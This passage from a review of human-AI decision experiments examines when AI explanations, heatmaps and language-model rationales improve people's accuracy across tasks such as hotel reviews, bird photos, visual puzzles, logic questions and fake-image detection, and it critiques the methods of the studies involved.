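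Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that shows how much the task can matter. The experiment kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. The AI's help sometimes included a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
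| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People with the AI scored 4 points below the better of people alone and the AI alone on reviews, and 9 points above it on birds. The average of these results is a gain of 2.5 points, which is not close to either one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. Across all their experiments, the estimate was 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

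Averaging can also hide an effect of explanations when the AI's accuracy differs between experiments. If explanations make people follow the AI's advice more often, people become more accurate when the AI is usually right and less accurate when it is usually wrong. A meta-analysis of one experiment of each kind might therefore find almost no effect, even though people followed the advice more often in both. Pooling how often people follow right advice, and separately how often they follow wrong advice, would reveal this, but the meta-analyses pool people's overall accuracy.

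Raees and Papangelis examined reliance in their review of 22 experiments. The help that researchers tested, including explanations, made reliance more appropriate in seven experiments and less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six. Raees and Papangelis did not pool the effect sizes, and the experiments measured appropriate reliance in different ways.

An average across experiments can also hide differences between those that gave people feedback and those that didn't. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. When people saw explanations and also learned whether their answers were right, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, but with explanations and no feedback they tended to do worse. Perhaps feedback lets people learn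 which explanations go with wrong answers. But nobody assigned feedback at random across these papers, so the experiments with feedback may differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The paper recommends experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

### Heatmaps, sorted by task

Müller's 2025 review of heatmaps in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* covers 68 studies from 52 publications. It sorts the results by task, AI, heatmap, image, person and comparison group instead of averaging them. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 33 found no effect in at least one and 14 found harm in at least one. A study can count in all three groups. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

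The review's most useful distinction is between tasks about the AI and tasks about the image. In 37 studies, people had to work out something about the AI, such as what it would answer. In 27, they had to decide something about the image, such as which species it showed. Four studies included both.

| What people had to do | Usual result with heatmaps |
| --- | --- |
| Notice that the AI relies on a misleading cue, such as snow | Helped |
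| Learn how the AI correctly tells similar classes apart | Helped, in two publications |
| Work out why the AI confuses two similar classes | Didn't help |
| Classify everyday objects | Didn't help |
| Classify similar species, medical images or other hard cases | Rarely helped |
| Learn to recognise a category, with heatmaps as feedback during training | Helped, in two publications |

Müller concludes that heatmaps help when people need to know where to look. Someone learning to recognise a butterfly may not know which part of the wing matters, and a heatmap can show them. It helps less when someone is guessing a person's age, because they already look at the wrinkles. This conclusion fits the experiments with faces, foxes and huskies, but Müller based the categories on the same results they were meant to explain, so it is partly an interpretation after the fact.

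Heatmaps may add nothing even when the task is to understand the AI. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* tested them with an AI that finds objects in a scene. Seeing what the AI had detected improved some kinds of understanding, and adding heatmaps brought no further benefit. People already looked at the features that mattered to the AI, so they could guess its reasons without heatmaps.

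The effect of heatmaps also depended heavily on whether the AI was right, but in opposite ways for the two kinds of task. In tasks about the AI, heatmaps mostly helped when it was wrong, because they could reveal that it had used the background. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right, so they did not help people catch its mistakes. For example, in a 2019 experiment by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps helped doctors recognise a disease that was present but led them to find disease in healthy images.

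By contrast, the abstract of the published version says that factors related to the explanation had "surprisingly little impact" (Müller). This refers mainly to different ways of computing and drawing heatmaps, and to whether they mark sensible areas. Müller's conclusion comes from comparing findings across studies, which involves more judgement than a count. A simple count seems to suggest the opposite, since 36 studies found that the explanation method mattered and only 14 found that the AI's accuracy did. But most studies compared several methods, which gave them many chances to find a difference, while few varied the AI's accuracy.

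Some kinds of explanation may still work better than others. In 25 studies, researchers compared ordinary heatmaps with extended heatmaps or other explanations, such as similar images, and the ordinary heatmaps did worse in 19. Heatmaps that also showed what the AI had recognised in the marked area did better than plain ones in every study that tested them. Some of this advantage may come from researchers testing their own techniques, since about half of the publications reported studies meant to evaluate a new one. Haag, who looked at decisions on many kinds of data, found no significant difference between explanations that mark important features, those that show similar cases and those that show what would change the AI's answer.

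There is little evidence on the role of expertise. At least 62% of the studies used lay people, and only one examined how the effect of heatmaps depends on users' knowledge of the subject. In that study, more experienced radiologists benefited from finely detailed heatmaps, while the choice of colours mattered more for less experienced ones.

### Why the comparison group matters

Studies disagree partly because they compared heatmaps with different things. The weakest comparison in Müller's review is with guessing. Participants in *HIVE* did better with heatmaps than they would have by guessing, but they had no class names, so almost any information about the AI's answer would have helped them. Even so, no study in the review that compared heatmaps with guessing found that heatmaps did better in every condition.

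Random or AI-independent heatmaps are a stricter comparison for real heatmaps. When people had to predict the AI's answers, AI-independent heatmaps were worse than no heatmaps, so real ones looked useful by comparison. This did not happen in the experiment with everyday photos and dog breeds.

People with heatmaps usually did no better than the AI alone. In the few studies where they did, people without heatmaps or with deliberately uninformative ones often improved by a similar amount, so the heatmaps probably weren't the reason.

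The same results can therefore support different conclusions, depending on the comparison. People shown a heatmap might do better than chance and better than people without an AI, but only as well as people shown just the AI's label, and worse than the AI alone.

### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

Reviews can only compare tasks across experiments that also differ in other ways. Cohen, Feng and colleagues tried similar kinds of help on two tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. In the other, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

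In the first puzzle experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few sentences from a language model.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

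People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence did not change. The explanation then raised their confidence (p = 0.010). It did not improve accuracy, which may be because people who had already answered twice were reluctant to revise again.

The next experiment avoided that problem by giving each person one kind of help from the start. It had five groups of 20 people, and the AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. People without an AI were right 24.6% of the time, while the four groups with an AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. There were no significant differences between those that saw only an answer and those that also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option.

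The results for the logic questions were very different. Four more groups of 20 people answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

| Help with the logic questions | Correct answers | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the correct answer when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
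| Answer and expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Language-model explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with showing only the AI's answer, to well above the AI's own 60%. About 16 of those points came from questions the AI got right and 8 from questions it got wrong. The explanations therefore did more than make people more compliant, which would have led them to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, which is much harder with a description of shapes in a puzzle.

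The figures are rough, though, because each group had only 20 people. Those for the AI's mistakes are especially rough. Each person saw only four wrong answers, which makes 80 judgements per group, so one explanation with an obvious flaw could change the result considerably. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, so one is probably a copying error.

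The contrast between the tasks could have other causes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 explained the logic questions, so the logic explanations may have been better. The expert-written explanations also suited a verbal task, yet they raised accuracy by only 7 points. The kind of task therefore can't be the only factor, and the way an explanation is written probably matters too. Researchers could separate these two factors by having the same model explain both tasks and assigning people to a task at random.

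### Faked images

Detecting AI-made and manipulated images is an obvious use for explanations, because people are poor at it. *AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people correctly told real images from synthetic ones only 61% of the time, and AI detectors did far better. As with the hotel reviews, the AI is strong and people have little to check it against, but some faults in images, such as a hand with six fingers, are easy to recognise once someone points them out.

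Narang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested *LayLens*, a tool that marks suspicious regions of an image, explains in simple words why they look fake and shows what the original might have looked like. Fifteen people each looked at ten manipulated images. They preferred the simple explanations to technical ones in 65.3% of cases, and 80% said the experience had made them more confident about detecting fakes in future.

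These results measure preference and confidence, not whether people became better at detecting fakes. In the puzzle experiment, explanations raised confidence while accuracy stayed the same. Every image in the *LayLens* test was fake, so a person who called everything fake would have been right each time. A tool that made people suspicious of all images could score well in such a test but lead a journalist, for example, to reject a genuine photo.

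Poletti and colleagues tested whether heatmaps mark the places people find suspicious. They had 100 participants mark one or two points on fake images and compared these points with the output of 16 heatmap methods. In images of people, participants mostly chose faces and hands. The heatmaps matched participants' choices better in images without people.

A heatmap that matches the areas people choose may be easier to understand, but the match doesn't make it more useful for decisions. It adds little if it marks a strange hand that the person has already noticed. Marking a patch of background that the person overlooked could reveal something new, but the heatmap would then score badly for agreement with human choices. A test of whether heatmaps improve decisions would need both real and fake images, including some that the detector gets wrong, and a group that sees only the detector's verdict.
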